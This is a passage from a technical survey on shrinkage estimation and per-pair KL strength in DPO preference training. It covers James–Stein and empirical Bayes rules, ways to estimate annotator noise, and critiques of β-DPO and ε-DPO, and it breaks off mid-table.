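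The best uniform factor also depends on how the trainer weights the errors, whereas each b_i is best for its own example under any weighting. This matters when reading the statistical literature, where the uniform method is usually a James–Stein rule adapted to unequal noise. The adapted rule divides each measurement by its standard error so that all have noise variance 1, applies the James–Stein rule, and multiplies each result by its standard error. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution* (Sinha and Hart, 2018) points out that the factor is still the same for every measurement, so the procedure doesn't shrink noisier measurements more.

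This James–Stein rule also uses a shrinkage factor suited to errors weighted by 1/σ_i². In a large two-group dataset, that factor would be 0.68 and the mean unweighted error would be 1.09. A uniform factor tuned for unweighted error would lower that mean error to 0.68, so published comparisons with this rule can make adaptive shrinkage look better than it would against a tuned β.

### Estimating the prior variance

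To use adaptive factors, the trainer needs τ² as well as the noise variances. Efron and Morris showed that when the noise levels are equal and the prior is normal, the James–Stein rule achieves, without knowing τ², a fraction 1 − 2/k of the improvement possible with known τ², where k is the number of examples (restated in Tan, 2015, *Improved minimax estimation of a multivariate normal mean under heteroscedasticity*). This fraction is 89% with 18 examples and 99.8% with 1,000.

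When the noise differs across examples, Efron and Morris assumed normal margins with a common variance τ² and estimated τ² by maximum likelihood. Each ĝ_i² − σ_i² is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of τ². The maximum likelihood estimate averages these with weights of 1/(τ² + σ_i²)², so less noisy examples count for more. Since the weights depend on τ², one starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimate converges.

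This rule has no equally simple guarantee, but a standard large-sample approximation indicates how many examples it needs. In the two-group case with 1,000 examples, the estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 0.08. This estimation error raises the mean error by roughly 0.0005, compared with a possible gain of 0.18. With 50 examples, the increase is still only about 0.01.

A preference dataset has enough pairs that τ² should not be hard to estimate if the normal model is roughly right. The noise variances σ_i² are harder to estimate because each pair has its own and often only one label. Most theorems on adaptive shrinkage also assume that errors are independent across examples. A reward model that overrates long answers makes the same error on many pairs, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't average it out.

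### Choosing the factors by an unbiased risk estimate

Maximum likelihood picks the τ² that best explains the spread of the data. If the normal prior is wrong, that τ² may not give the shrinkage factors with the lowest error. Xie, Kou and Brown (2012) proposed estimating the error directly and minimizing the estimate. Kou and Yang (2015), in *Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models*, extended the method to problems where other variables help predict the true values.

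The estimate is easy to derive. For a fixed factor c_i and a true margin g_i, the expected error is c_i²σ_i² + (1 − c_i)²g_i². The trainer doesn't know g_i², but ĝ_i² − σ_i² equals it on average. Substituting gives

estimated error = average over i of [(1 − c_i)²·ĝ_i² + (2c_i − 1)·σ_i²]

which contains only known quantities. Its expected value is the true error whatever the margins are, so it needs no prior at all. On any one example the estimate is poor and can even be negative, but over many examples the mistakes average out.

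The trainer can't simply minimize this over a separate c_i for every example, because each factor would then be 1 − σ_i²/ĝ_i², or zero if that is negative, and would depend on a single observation. Xie, Kou and Brown considered two restrictions. One keeps the formula τ²/(τ² + σ_i²) and searches only over τ² and the centre. The other drops the formula and requires only that noisier examples get factors no larger than those of less noisy ones. Sinha and Hart observe that the second version usually produces far fewer distinct factors than examples, so in practice it sorts the data into a small number of noise bands.

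Kou and Yang prove that, as the number of examples grows, the rule chosen this way does at least as well as any other rule in the same restricted family, including one chosen with knowledge of the true values. The noise must have a known variance, no skew and a finite fourth moment, but it doesn't have to be normal. The averages of σ_i⁴, g_i² and σ_i²g_i² must also stay bounded. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so a trainer can't use it to work out how many examples are enough.

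In simulations with 20 to 500 units, the method clearly beat James–Stein and both standard empirical Bayes rules when precise units had systematically higher true values, which violates the prior's assumption that true values are independent of precision. In a second simulation, where true values rose with the noise, James–Stein beat all the adaptive rules at small and moderate sample sizes, and the version with the looser restriction overtook it only at larger ones.

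They also predicted second-half batting averages in the 2005 baseball season from the first-half records of 567 players. The table gives prediction error as a share of the error from using the raw first-half averages. All three rules shrink towards the same kind of centre, either a weighted average or a weighted regression. The regressions use the number of at-bats and, for the full set of players, whether each player is a pitcher.

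| Rule | All players, no predictors | All players, with predictors | Pitchers, with predictors | Non-pitchers, with predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James–Stein (uniform) | 0.525 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.262 |
| Unbiased risk estimate, one τ² | 0.629 | 0.188 | 0.112 | 0.268 |
| Unbiased risk estimate, looser version | 0.499 | 0.184 | 0.083 | 0.256 |

Adaptive shrinkage made little difference except among pitchers. On the full dataset, adding two predictors reduced the error far more than choosing between uniform and adaptive factors did. For pitchers, James–Stein did worst of all the shrinkage rules, which Kou and Yang attribute to its single factor. The regression prediction alone, ignoring each pitcher's own record, scored 0.087, so the uniform rule had given those records too much weight. A uniform factor tuned on prediction error could have avoided much of that loss, so even for pitchers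 the table probably overstates the benefit of adaptive shrinkage over a well-tuned uniform factor.

### Priors of any shape

So far the estimate has been a fixed fraction of ĝ_i. This is the posterior mean when the margins are normally distributed, but preference margins may not be. A dataset could contain many near-ties and a smaller cluster of pairs where one response is plainly wrong. Nonparametric empirical Bayes estimates the distribution of true margins from the data without assuming its shape.

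Jiang and Zhang (2009), in *General maximum likelihood empirical Bayes estimation of normal means*, choose the prior that makes the observed measurements most probable among all possible distributions, then use it to compute posterior means. In their experiments, they spread the prior over a grid of about 1,000 points and adjusted the weights in 100 rounds. They generated 1,000 true values, each either zero or a fixed positive number, and added noise of variance 1. Using the raw measurements as estimates would give a total squared error of about 1,000.

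| True values | James–Stein | Nonparametric | Best rule if the prior were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 3, the rest at 0 | 45 | 39 | 27 |
| 50 at 5, the rest at 0 | 556 | 58 | 46 |
| 500 at 3, the rest at 0 | 822 | 459 | 443 |
| 500 at 7, the rest at 0 | 954 | 18 | 8 |

When half the values are at 7 and half at 0, a measurement of 6 almost certainly belongs to the upper cluster, and the nonparametric rule moves it up towards 7. James–Stein can only shrink it towards 0. The nonparametric rule's very large gain comes from adapting to each measurement's value, not to its noise, since every measurement here has the same noise variance.

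Jiang and Zhang also prove that the method's error approaches that of the best rule that applies one function to every measurement. They assume independent normal noise of variance 1 and true values that aren't too far from a common centre. The number of examples n, multiplied by the best achievable error per example, must also grow faster than (log n)⁵. That error can't exceed 1, and n itself overtakes (log n)⁵ only at about 330,000, so the theorem, read literally, gives little assurance for a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. Jiang and Zhang call the powers of the logarithm in their bounds crude, and the results with 1,000 values suggest that the method needs much less data than the proof requires.

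Recovering the prior itself is much harder than computing good posterior means. According to *Large-Scale Estimation under Unknown Heteroskedasticity* (2025), the error in an estimated prior can shrink as slowly as 1/log n. At that rate, going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it. The posterior mean needs less, because it depends on the prior only through the density of the noisy measurements:

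posterior mean = ĝ_i + σ_i² · (slope of the log density at ĝ_i)

Noise smooths this density, making it easier to estimate than the underlying prior. When noise levels differ, the trainer needs the density at each level. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) cites work by Jiang (2020) and by Soloff, Guntuboyina and Sen (2021) that extends nonparametric maximum likelihood to unequal noise.

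### Why minimax rules can shrink the wrong examples

The comparisons above use a rule's average error over the distribution of true margins. Stein's original result was stronger because the improvement held for every possible set of true values. In this setting, a rule is minimax if its expected total error never exceeds that of the raw measurements. The James–Stein rule is minimax and also close to the Bayes rule when all measurements are equally noisy. When noise levels differ, being minimax can conflict with having low average error, and a minimax rule may even shrink precise measurements more than noisy ones.

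Morris and Lysy show this with success rates for heart bypass surgery at 31 New York hospitals, where the noise variances differ by more than a factor of 20. The table gives the fraction of each hospital's own estimate that remains after shrinkage under a minimax rule due to Hudson and Berger, the uniform James–Stein rule, and a Bayes rule with a vague prior on τ².

| Hospital | Patients | Minimax | Uniform | Bayes |
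|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 484 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 26 | 729 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 1,340 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The minimax rule keeps nearly all of an estimate based on 67 patients and discards one based on 1,340. Hospital 26 had a poor record, 2.8 standard errors below the state average, but the rule makes it look almost average. The rule still lowers the estimated total error by 36%, from 49.1 to 31.3, but few hospital directors would accept it as a fair use of the data.

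Tan gives a condition that helps explain the reversal. Let a_i set how strongly a rule shrinks example i relative to the others, with the overall amount of shrinkage estimated from the data. A minimax rule with those weights is available if

sum of all σ_i²·a_i  >  2 × the largest σ_i²·a_i

The condition fails when one noisy example dominates the total. The problem is then close to estimating a single mean, where no rule beats the raw measurement for every true value. Berger's weights, a_i = 1/σ_i², make all the products equal, so the condition holds whenever there are at least three examples. Bayes weights, a_i = σ_i²/(σ_i² + τ²), concentrate the total in the noisiest examples.

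One of Tan's examples has ten measurements, three with noise variances of 40, 20 and 10 and seven with a noise variance of 1. Uniform weights give a sum of 77, just short of the 80 that the condition requires. Bayes weights with τ² = 1 fall further short, with a sum of 71 against a required 78.

Morris and Lysy conclude that substantially unequal noise nearly forces a minimax rule to shrink noisier estimates less. Tan's later condition suggests that this conclusion is too strong. For the 31 hospitals, with τ² fixed in advance at 0.66 (close to one of Morris and Lysy's estimates), the Bayes products sum to about 36 and twice the largest is about 14, so a minimax rule with Bayes weights exists even for these hospitals. The condition also holds for a two-group dataset of 1,000 examples, where the sum is 1,625 and twice the largest is 6.4.

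Tan also constructs a rule that is always minimax and, on average, does almost as well as the Bayes rule. It uses Berger's weights for the few examples where shrinkage matters most and Bayes weights for the others. If the assumed normal prior is right, the rule's expected total error exceeds the Bayes rule's by at most the sum of the four largest values of σ_i⁴/(σ_i² + τ²). For the 1,000 examples, this sum is 12.8, so the rule's error is at most 512.8, compared with 500 for the Bayes rule and 680 for the best uniform factor.

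When a preference dataset has tens of thousands of pairs and none is vastly noisier than the others, the trainer can shrink the noisy pairs most, as the Bayes rule requires, and still be protected against an unfavorable set of true margins.

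## Estimating how noisy each preference label is

The rule β_i = β0 · (1 + σ_i²/τ²) requires a noise variance for every pair, but a single preference label has no spread from which to measure one. In the classical applications, the variance can be computed from the data. For example, the sampling variance of a batting average follows from the number of at-bats.

### What one label cannot reveal

Suppose the trainer shuffles the order of the two responses in each pair, and let p_i be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first one. Because of the shuffling, the p_i average 0.5. Every p_i might be 0.5, in which case the labels are pure noise, or half might be 0 and half 1, in which case the labels contain no noise. With one label per pair, the labels alone look like fair coin flips in both cases, however many pairs there are. A model trained to predict the labels from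 the responses could distinguish the two cases, since only the second has predictable labels, but the noise estimate would then depend on how well the model generalizes.

A second label per pair helps. Two independent annotators agree on pair i with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², and averaging over the dataset gives

agreement rate = 1/2 + 2 · (variance of the p_i)

If annotators agree 73% of the time, the p_i have a variance of 0.115, out of a maximum of 0.25. Real agreement rates are similar. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human re-annotation matched the original human labels on 81% of objective tasks and 76% of subjective ones, which would imply variances of 0.155 and 0.13. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that both labels come from the same process.

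*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) covers the general case of t yes-or-no observations per item. The data determine the first t moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t) and carry no further information about it. The estimate of the k-th moment is the share of k-label subsets of a pair's labels in which the first response wins all k, averaged over pairs.

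They also prove that, with t labels per pair, the worst-case error in the estimated distribution is more than 1/(4t), however many items there are. The error is the average distance the estimated values of p would have to move to match the true distribution. The bound is 0.25 with one label per pair and 0.05 with five. Their method has an error of order 1/t given enough items, whereas treating each item's observed share as its true p gives an error of order 1/√t. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) describes a maximum likelihood alternative, which picks the distribution of p that makes the observed counts most probable. Jiang and Zhang's method does the same for normal measurements.

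### From votes to an estimate

A variance of 0.115 doesn't fix the shape of the distribution. A convenient choice is the symmetric Beta distribution, which has one parameter, a, and a variance of 1/(4(2a + 1)). Setting a = 0.587 gives 0.115. If a response then wins w of n votes, the posterior mean of its preference rate is

(w + a) / (n + 2a)

as though each response had started with 0.587 of a vote. One vote gives 1.587/2.174, or 73%. This has to equal the agreement rate, since it is the chance that a second annotator would vote the same way. The log-odds are about 1.0. Five votes out of five give 5.587/6.174, or about 90%, with log-odds of about 2.25, where the raw share of 100% would have infinite log-odds. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DIAG*, use the same formula in a DPO pipeline, although they apply it to mathematics topics, to estimate how often each one yields a usable preference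 pair.

The penalized objective requires the posterior mean of the reward margin, which is higher than these log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model the margin is the log-odds of p_i, and with this prior its posterior mean is 1.7 after one vote and 3.2 after five out of five. The earlier figures are lower because averaging p before taking log-odds gives less weight to the possibility that p is very close to 1. The estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. If the margins were normally distributed and annotators still agreed 73% of the time, one vote would imply a margin of about 1.55. Two labels per pair aren't enough to determine which prior is right.

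If every pair has one vote, every pair gets the same estimate, so the Beta prior shrinks them all equally. To adapt the shrinkage to each pair, a trainer needs either vote counts that differ between pairs or some other information about each pair.

### Noise on two scales

Which pairs count as noisy depends on whether noise is measured on the probability or log-odds scale. With n votes, the observed share of wins has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when opinion is evenly split. The log-odds have an approximate variance of 1/(n·p(1 − p)), which is smallest at an even split. The table gives both variances for ten votes, along with the shrinkage factors that follow from the Beta prior above. The prior's variance is 0.115 on the probability scale and about 7.5 on the log-odds scale.

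| True preference rate | Noise variance of the share | Shrinkage factor | Noise variance of the log-odds | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 2.1 | 0.78 |

DPO fits log-odds, and on that scale the lopsided pair needs more shrinkage than the evenly split one. The order is reversed on the probability scale, so a trainer who measured noise as the variance of the vote share and raised β on the noisiest pairs would shrink the wrong ones.

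The log-odds figures are crude when the preference rate is near 0 or 1. At a rate of 0.95, ten votes are unanimous 60% of the time, which makes the observed log-odds infinite. The noise variance also depends on the true preference rate, which violates prior independence. Efron and Morris avoided this dependence in their analysis of batting averages by transforming the averages to a scale on which the noise is about the same for every true average. On such a scale, a pair's noise depends almost entirely on its number of votes, but the trainer has to convert the result back to log-odds before using it in DPO.

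### Repeated annotation

Asking several people to label the same pair is the most direct way to measure noise, but few datasets include more than one label per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several labels per comparison and could use only a small part of one source dataset, because most of its comparisons had a single labeller.

A trainer who only wants the variance of p across the dataset can collect second labels for a sample of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an estimated agreement rate of 73% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and the variance calculated from it, 0.115, would have a standard error of 0.007. This gives the spread of the prior but doesn't identify which pairs are noisy.

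Annotators can also disagree without either being wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody felt strongly. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these disagreements by hand and attributed most of them to taste or vague prompts. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

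If the policy is meant to serve the average person, an even split among annotators whose tastes differ is good evidence that the reward margin is near zero. The relevant noise for shrinkage is the uncertainty from asking only a few people. Asking more people reduces that uncertainty but doesn't remove the split.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows which labels can distinguish the possible causes of disagreement. An even split among anonymous forced choices could come from people who all choose at random, from two camps with firm opposite views, or from people who see a tie and guess. No number of such labels can distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice separates firm views from random choice, because the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves depends only on stable differences between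 people. When a pair splits people evenly, different people disagree half the time. If each person always repeats their answer, the whole split is stable, and if they contradict themselves half the time, none of it is.

Detecting hidden ties also requires letting annotators abstain. In simulations, only combining repeats with abstentions reliably identified all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues built the simulated data from the assumptions of their proofs, so the results show that the estimators work under those assumptions but don't show how real annotators behave. People may, for instance, remember and repeat their first answer, which would make random choices look like firm preferences.

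### Stated confidence

Annotators can also rate how strongly they prefer a response, which costs much less than collecting a second label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested these ratings by asking ten participants to judge the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) they had first marked "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had first marked "slightly better".

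These repeat rates correspond to log-odds of 1.04 and 0.35, so a "much better" label would count about three times as much as a "slightly better" one. But the sample is small, and the gap of 15 percentage points between the two rates has a standard error of about 11. The test also used the same people both times, so it can't show whether others would agree with a strongly held preference.

Stated strength mixes up the size of a preference with its reliability, since an annotator can be quite sure that one response is slightly better. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) points out that annotators also use rating scales differently, which can look like noise when a trainer pools their scores. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger. It then uses the reward margin of the weaker preference as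 the minimum margin for the stronger one.

They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using comparisons derived from scores that language models gave the responses. One version classified held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. It also beat a version of DPO that used the score differences directly. This suggests that comparisons of strength carry useful information about margins, but Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether these comparisons predict how often people disagree.

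### Disagreement among reward models

If ĝ_i comes from a reward model, the trainer can fit several such models and measure how much their estimates vary. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models the same way and used them to score the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The table gives the variance across the ten models, on a reward scale from 1 to 20.

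| Type of prompt | Score of the preferred response (mean) | Difference between responses (mean) | Difference between responses (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The variance of a single score overstates the noise in a margin, because some models score both responses higher than other models do, and this cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On average, margins are 26 times noisier for chat than for reasoning, and adaptive shrinkage needs this kind of spread.

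An ensemble like this measures how much the estimate depends on the randomness of training. All ten models were trained on the same labels, so they would share any error they learned from those labels, such as a preference for long answers. Capturing the noise from a limited sample of labels would require training each model on its own resampled dataset. Small ensembles also estimate variances poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at about 71% with five models. In the two-group example, an error of about that size removed roughly a fifth of the gain from adapting.

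The margin from a single reward model is an even weaker guide to label noise. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 scores and compared its predictions with the individual annotations. The model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and some the other, the gap was 1.34, almost as large as for an agreed winner. A model trained to predict a distribution of rewards was better at identifying these divisive pairs, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

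### Penalties that grow with uncertainty

Several methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) gives this penalty a separate coefficient from the KL penalty. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), the reward model outputs a mean and a spread for each response, and training penalizes responses whose reward is uncertain. Like the pessimistic rule of Hahami and colleagues, these methods lower an uncertain reward whether it was high or low, whereas shrinkage moves it towards the prior centre and so raises it if it was below that centre.

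A penalty of this kind can also have no effect on the DPO loss. The derivation in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) subtracts an uncertainty that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, come closer to a per-example KL strength. For each generated response, their objective is

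reward − σ_i² · log(π/π_ref)

so the variance of the reward takes the place of β. This resembles the shrinkage rule when noise dominates, but goes further when it doesn't. Between noise variances of 0.25 and 4, their penalty grows by a factor of 16, while β0 · (1 + σ_i²/τ²) with τ² = 1 grows by a factor of 4. As σ_i² approaches zero their penalty disappears, whereas the shrinkage rule still keeps β0.

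For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, the experiments compared 80 policies trained with this objective to 80 trained with an ordinary KL penalty. For GPT-2 with a ten-model ensemble, 29% of policies trained with the ordinary penalty were worse than the reference model, compared with 5% of those trained with this objective. The share was also lower with this objective in the other six combinations, though in one it fell only from 48% to 41%. Average rewards did not differ significantly between the two methods in any of the seven.

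It is hard to tell how much of this came from adapting the penalty to each example, because its average strength changed too. The penalty's coefficient is 1 in the ordinary objective and σ_i² in the new one. A uniformly stronger penalty might also have made the results less variable. In six of the combinations, a language model supplied a range of scores and the experimenters drew the noisy reward from it, so the method used the exact noise variance.

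In another experiment, they narrowed the range of scores from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the noise levels more alike. The ordinary policies' rewards then varied 1.8 times as much as the variance-aware policies' rewards, down from 4.5 times. This fits shrinkage theory, but the narrower range also reduced the noise itself, which weakened the new penalty.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* has a better comparison. To minimize the probability of ending up worse than the reference model, its method, RAPO, subtracts a variance-weighted average reward for each prompt, divides the result by the variance σ_i², and keeps the usual KL limit. For small updates and normal noise, a uniform penalty changes how far the policy moves but not its direction, so it can't change that probability. Weighting by inverse variance gives the direction that minimizes it.

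Banerjee and colleagues compared RAPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at five limits on the distance from the reference model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the risk was 28% to 64% with plain PPO and 5% to 7% with RAPO. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward barely helped, leaving the risk at 27% to 62%. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, RAPO made almost no difference at the two tightest limits but cut the risk from 38% to 25% at the loosest.

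Varying the KL limit is similar to tuning a uniform β, and on Qwen no setting of plain PPO came near RAPO. This is decent evidence that information about noise in individual rewards is useful. However, the evidence concerns the risk of doing harm. People usually choose β to raise the average reward, and a method can lower the risk of harm without doing that.

Their simulations also show a weakness of weighting the KL penalty by variance. When all 100 possible responses were equally likely under the reference model, the weighting reduced the risk from 19% to 6%. When the most likely response was 10,000 times as likely as the least likely, the risk fell only from 41% to 37%. A KL penalty favours changes to responses that are already likely, however noisy their rewards, and language models spread probability very unevenly across responses.

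### The policy's own margin

DPO produces an estimate of each reward margin, β·d_i, without extra computation. *β-DPO* uses the average of d over a batch to set β, as Rho describes. But d_i measures how far training has moved the policy on a pair, and it does not come with a variance. It is zero for every pair at the start and tends to grow during training. A large value can mean a clear preference or a wrong label that the policy has memorized, and a negative value can mean a wrong label or a correct one that the policy hasn't learned yet.

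When Chittepu and colleagues used one pair's margin as the minimum for another, the loss fluctuated and could explode, so they capped the margins and computed them from a slowly updated copy of the policy. They also compared the margins with differences between the language models' scores. The version that classified preferences most accurately was not the one whose margins matched best, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee useful margins. Neither check compares the margin with how often people disagree, a comparison a trainer would need before treating the margin as a measure of noise.

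### Soft labels

A trainer who has an estimated preference rate for each pair can use it directly as the training target. A soft label replaces "the first response won" with a probability q_i, and the DPO loss becomes

−q_i · log logistic(β·d_i) − (1 − q_i) · log logistic(−β·d_i)

The loss is lowest when β·d_i equals the log-odds of q_i, which is finite unless q_i is exactly 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, a single vote under the Beta prior (q = 0.73) gives a target of d = 9.9, and five votes out of five (q = 0.90) give 22.5. Ordinary labels discard this difference. Hahami and colleagues note that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same hard label.

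*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* defines q_i as the share of annotators who preferred a response, and for one dataset it counts several reward models as voters. A raw share still gives an infinite target when the voters are unanimous, so the posterior mean is safer. Hahami and colleagues suggest asking an AI labeller for a confidence score. This score would first need to be checked against repeated labels, because an overconfident labeller would again produce very large targets.

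Soft labels also avoid the step-size problem of a per-example β. At the start of training, a pair pushes the policy with strength β·(q_i − 1/2). With β = 0.1, this is 0.023 for the single vote and 0.040 for the five votes, so the less certain pair has less influence from the first step. If the policy overshoots a pair's target, the pair pushes it back toward that target.

When annotators disagree, a soft label can give the same target as a per-example β. If 8 of 10 annotators prefer a response, the Beta prior lowers the preference rate from 80% to 77% and the log-odds from 1.39 to 1.20. The soft label with β = 0.1 and the raw share with β_i = 0.116 both give d = 12.0. If all ten agree, the soft label still gives a finite target, but the raw share doesn't for any value of β_i.

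## Published methods that vary β by batch or by pair

Several published methods vary the KL strength β during training and reportedly outperform DPO with a fixed β. None estimates the noise variance σ_i² that the shrinkage rule requires. Most set β from the size of a margin, computed from the policy or a reward model. Some raise β on pairs with large margins, while others lower it.

### β-DPO: one β for each batch

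Wu and colleagues based β-DPO on an experiment with Pythia, a family of small open language models. They used Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues in which people chose between two responses from an AI assistant. They used the original pairs as a "low gap" dataset, since both responses came from the same assistant and were likely to be similar. To make a "high gap" dataset, they kept the preferred responses and replaced each rejected one with a response from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

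They then trained models with DPO at several values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on low-gap data cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap data, a larger β tended to raise the win rate. Wu and colleagues concluded that β should be larger where margins are larger.

The experiment is good evidence that the best β depends on the data, but the two datasets differ in more than their margins. In the high gap pairs, the preferred and rejected responses come from different models. A policy can therefore fit the labels by learning to recognize each model's style, and a larger β might help by discouraging this shortcut. A cleaner test would compare large and small margins among responses from a single source.

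β-DPO measures margins with the policy itself. For each pair it computes M_i = β0·d_i, the policy's own estimate of the reward margin, and then sets

β_batch = β0 · [1 + α · (average M_i in the batch − M0)]

Here M0 is a moving average of the margins in earlier batches, and α controls how much β changes when a batch's average margin differs from M0. With β0 = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above M0 gets a β of 0.13.

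Before computing β, the method also filters the batch by randomly keeping 80% of the pairs, with sampling weights that follow a normal curve centred on M0. A pair two standard deviations from M0 has about 14% of the weight of a pair at M0, so the filter usually removes pairs with extreme margins. Wu and colleagues argue that very negative margins often indicate labelling errors, and that the model has little left to learn from pairs with very large positive margins.

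They tested the two parts separately on Anthropic HH. Varying β alone raised the win rate by 1.0, 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points for models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Adding the filter brought the total gains to 4.0, 5.9 and 5.6 points. For the two smaller models, the filter therefore added more than varying β did. A filter can also help without any change to the KL strength.

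Some of these differences may be due to chance. In another test on the largest model, Wu and colleagues replaced the moving average with fixed values of M0. The win rate was about 56% with M0 = 5, 53% with M0 = 7 and 57% with M0 = 10. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to do worst, so a gap of two or three points between single runs probably means little.

Shrinkage theory also predicts almost no benefit from setting β by batch, because nearly every batch of 64 randomly chosen pairs contains about the same mixture of clean and noisy pairs. In the earlier two-group example, giving each batch its own ideal shrinkage factor would reduce the mean error by only 0.002, compared with 0.18 if each pair had its own. Any real gain from β-DPO therefore probably has another cause.

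### Why the per-pair version of β-DPO failed

Wu and colleagues also tried the same formula with a separate β for each pair. The table gives win rates on Anthropic HH for two mixtures of the low-gap and high-gap data.

| Rule for β | 10% high gap pairs | 40% high gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (DPO) | 50.2% | 29.2% |
| Set for each pair | 49.2% | 16.8% |
| Set for each batch | 57.7% | 34.9% |

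The per-pair rule also did badly with margins from separate reward models. In a test with SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 scores with one reward model were 53.7% for a fixed β, 49.1% for a β set by pair and 54.9% for a β set by batch. With a second reward model the order was the same, but the differences were smaller. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer. The scores are length-controlled to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

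Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to outliers, which receive extreme values of β that make some updates far too large. A more specific problem may be that the linear rule can make β negative, as Rho points out. With α = 0.6, this happens to any pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below M0, unless the code sets a minimum β. A negative β reverses the loss, so training pushes the policy towards the rejected response. Averaging over 64 pairs makes negative values much rarer. The failure is therefore evidence against this formula, but only weak evidence against giving each pair its own β.

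### ε-DPO: small changes for each pair

Lee and colleagues designed ε-DPO to adjust β for each pair without using batch averages. The method estimates whether the policy would separate the two responses more clearly if it had been trained with a slightly different β, because retraining to find out would be far too slow.

Under the penalized objective, if π is the optimal policy at β, then the optimal policy at β/λ is proportional to π^λ · π_ref^(1−λ). Lee and colleagues approximate this one token at a time, by mixing the scores that the policy and the reference model give each possible next token. Setting λ = 1 + ε approximates a slightly smaller β, and setting λ = 1 − ε approximates a slightly larger one. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the test needs no extra passes through either model.

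The method then compares the log-odds of the preferred response under the smaller, current and larger β:

- If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair's β becomes β/(1 + ε).
- If they rise steadily as β rises, it becomes β/(1 − ε).
- Otherwise β stays the same.

After each training step, the shared β that serves as the starting point moves to the average of the values in the batch.

For whole responses, this test would depend only on the sign of d. Under the formula above, the log-odds at β/λ equal the reference model's log-odds plus λ·d, so they rise with λ exactly when d is positive. The test would therefore lower β on pairs where the policy has moved towards the label and raise it where the policy has moved away. Working token by token changes the result for some pairs, because each token's probabilities need their own normalizing constant. Lee and colleagues show one pair with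 a clearly positive margin whose β goes up. On average, though, they found that pairs whose β goes up have smaller margins than those whose β goes down, as expected from the whole-response version.

Lee and colleagues used ε = 0.01, so each pair's β differs from the shared value by at most about 1%. In the two-group example, the best β for the noisy pairs is four times the best β for the clean ones. Moving every pair's β 1% in the right direction, starting from the best uniform factor, would achieve only about 2% of the possible gain.

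The shared β can change much more. With about 60,000 pairs in batches of 128, one pass through the data takes around 470 steps. If 60% of pairs lower β and 40% raise it, the shared value falls by about 0.2% per step and ends at roughly 40% of its starting value. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for a single β. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made the policy move away from the reference model faster.

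The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
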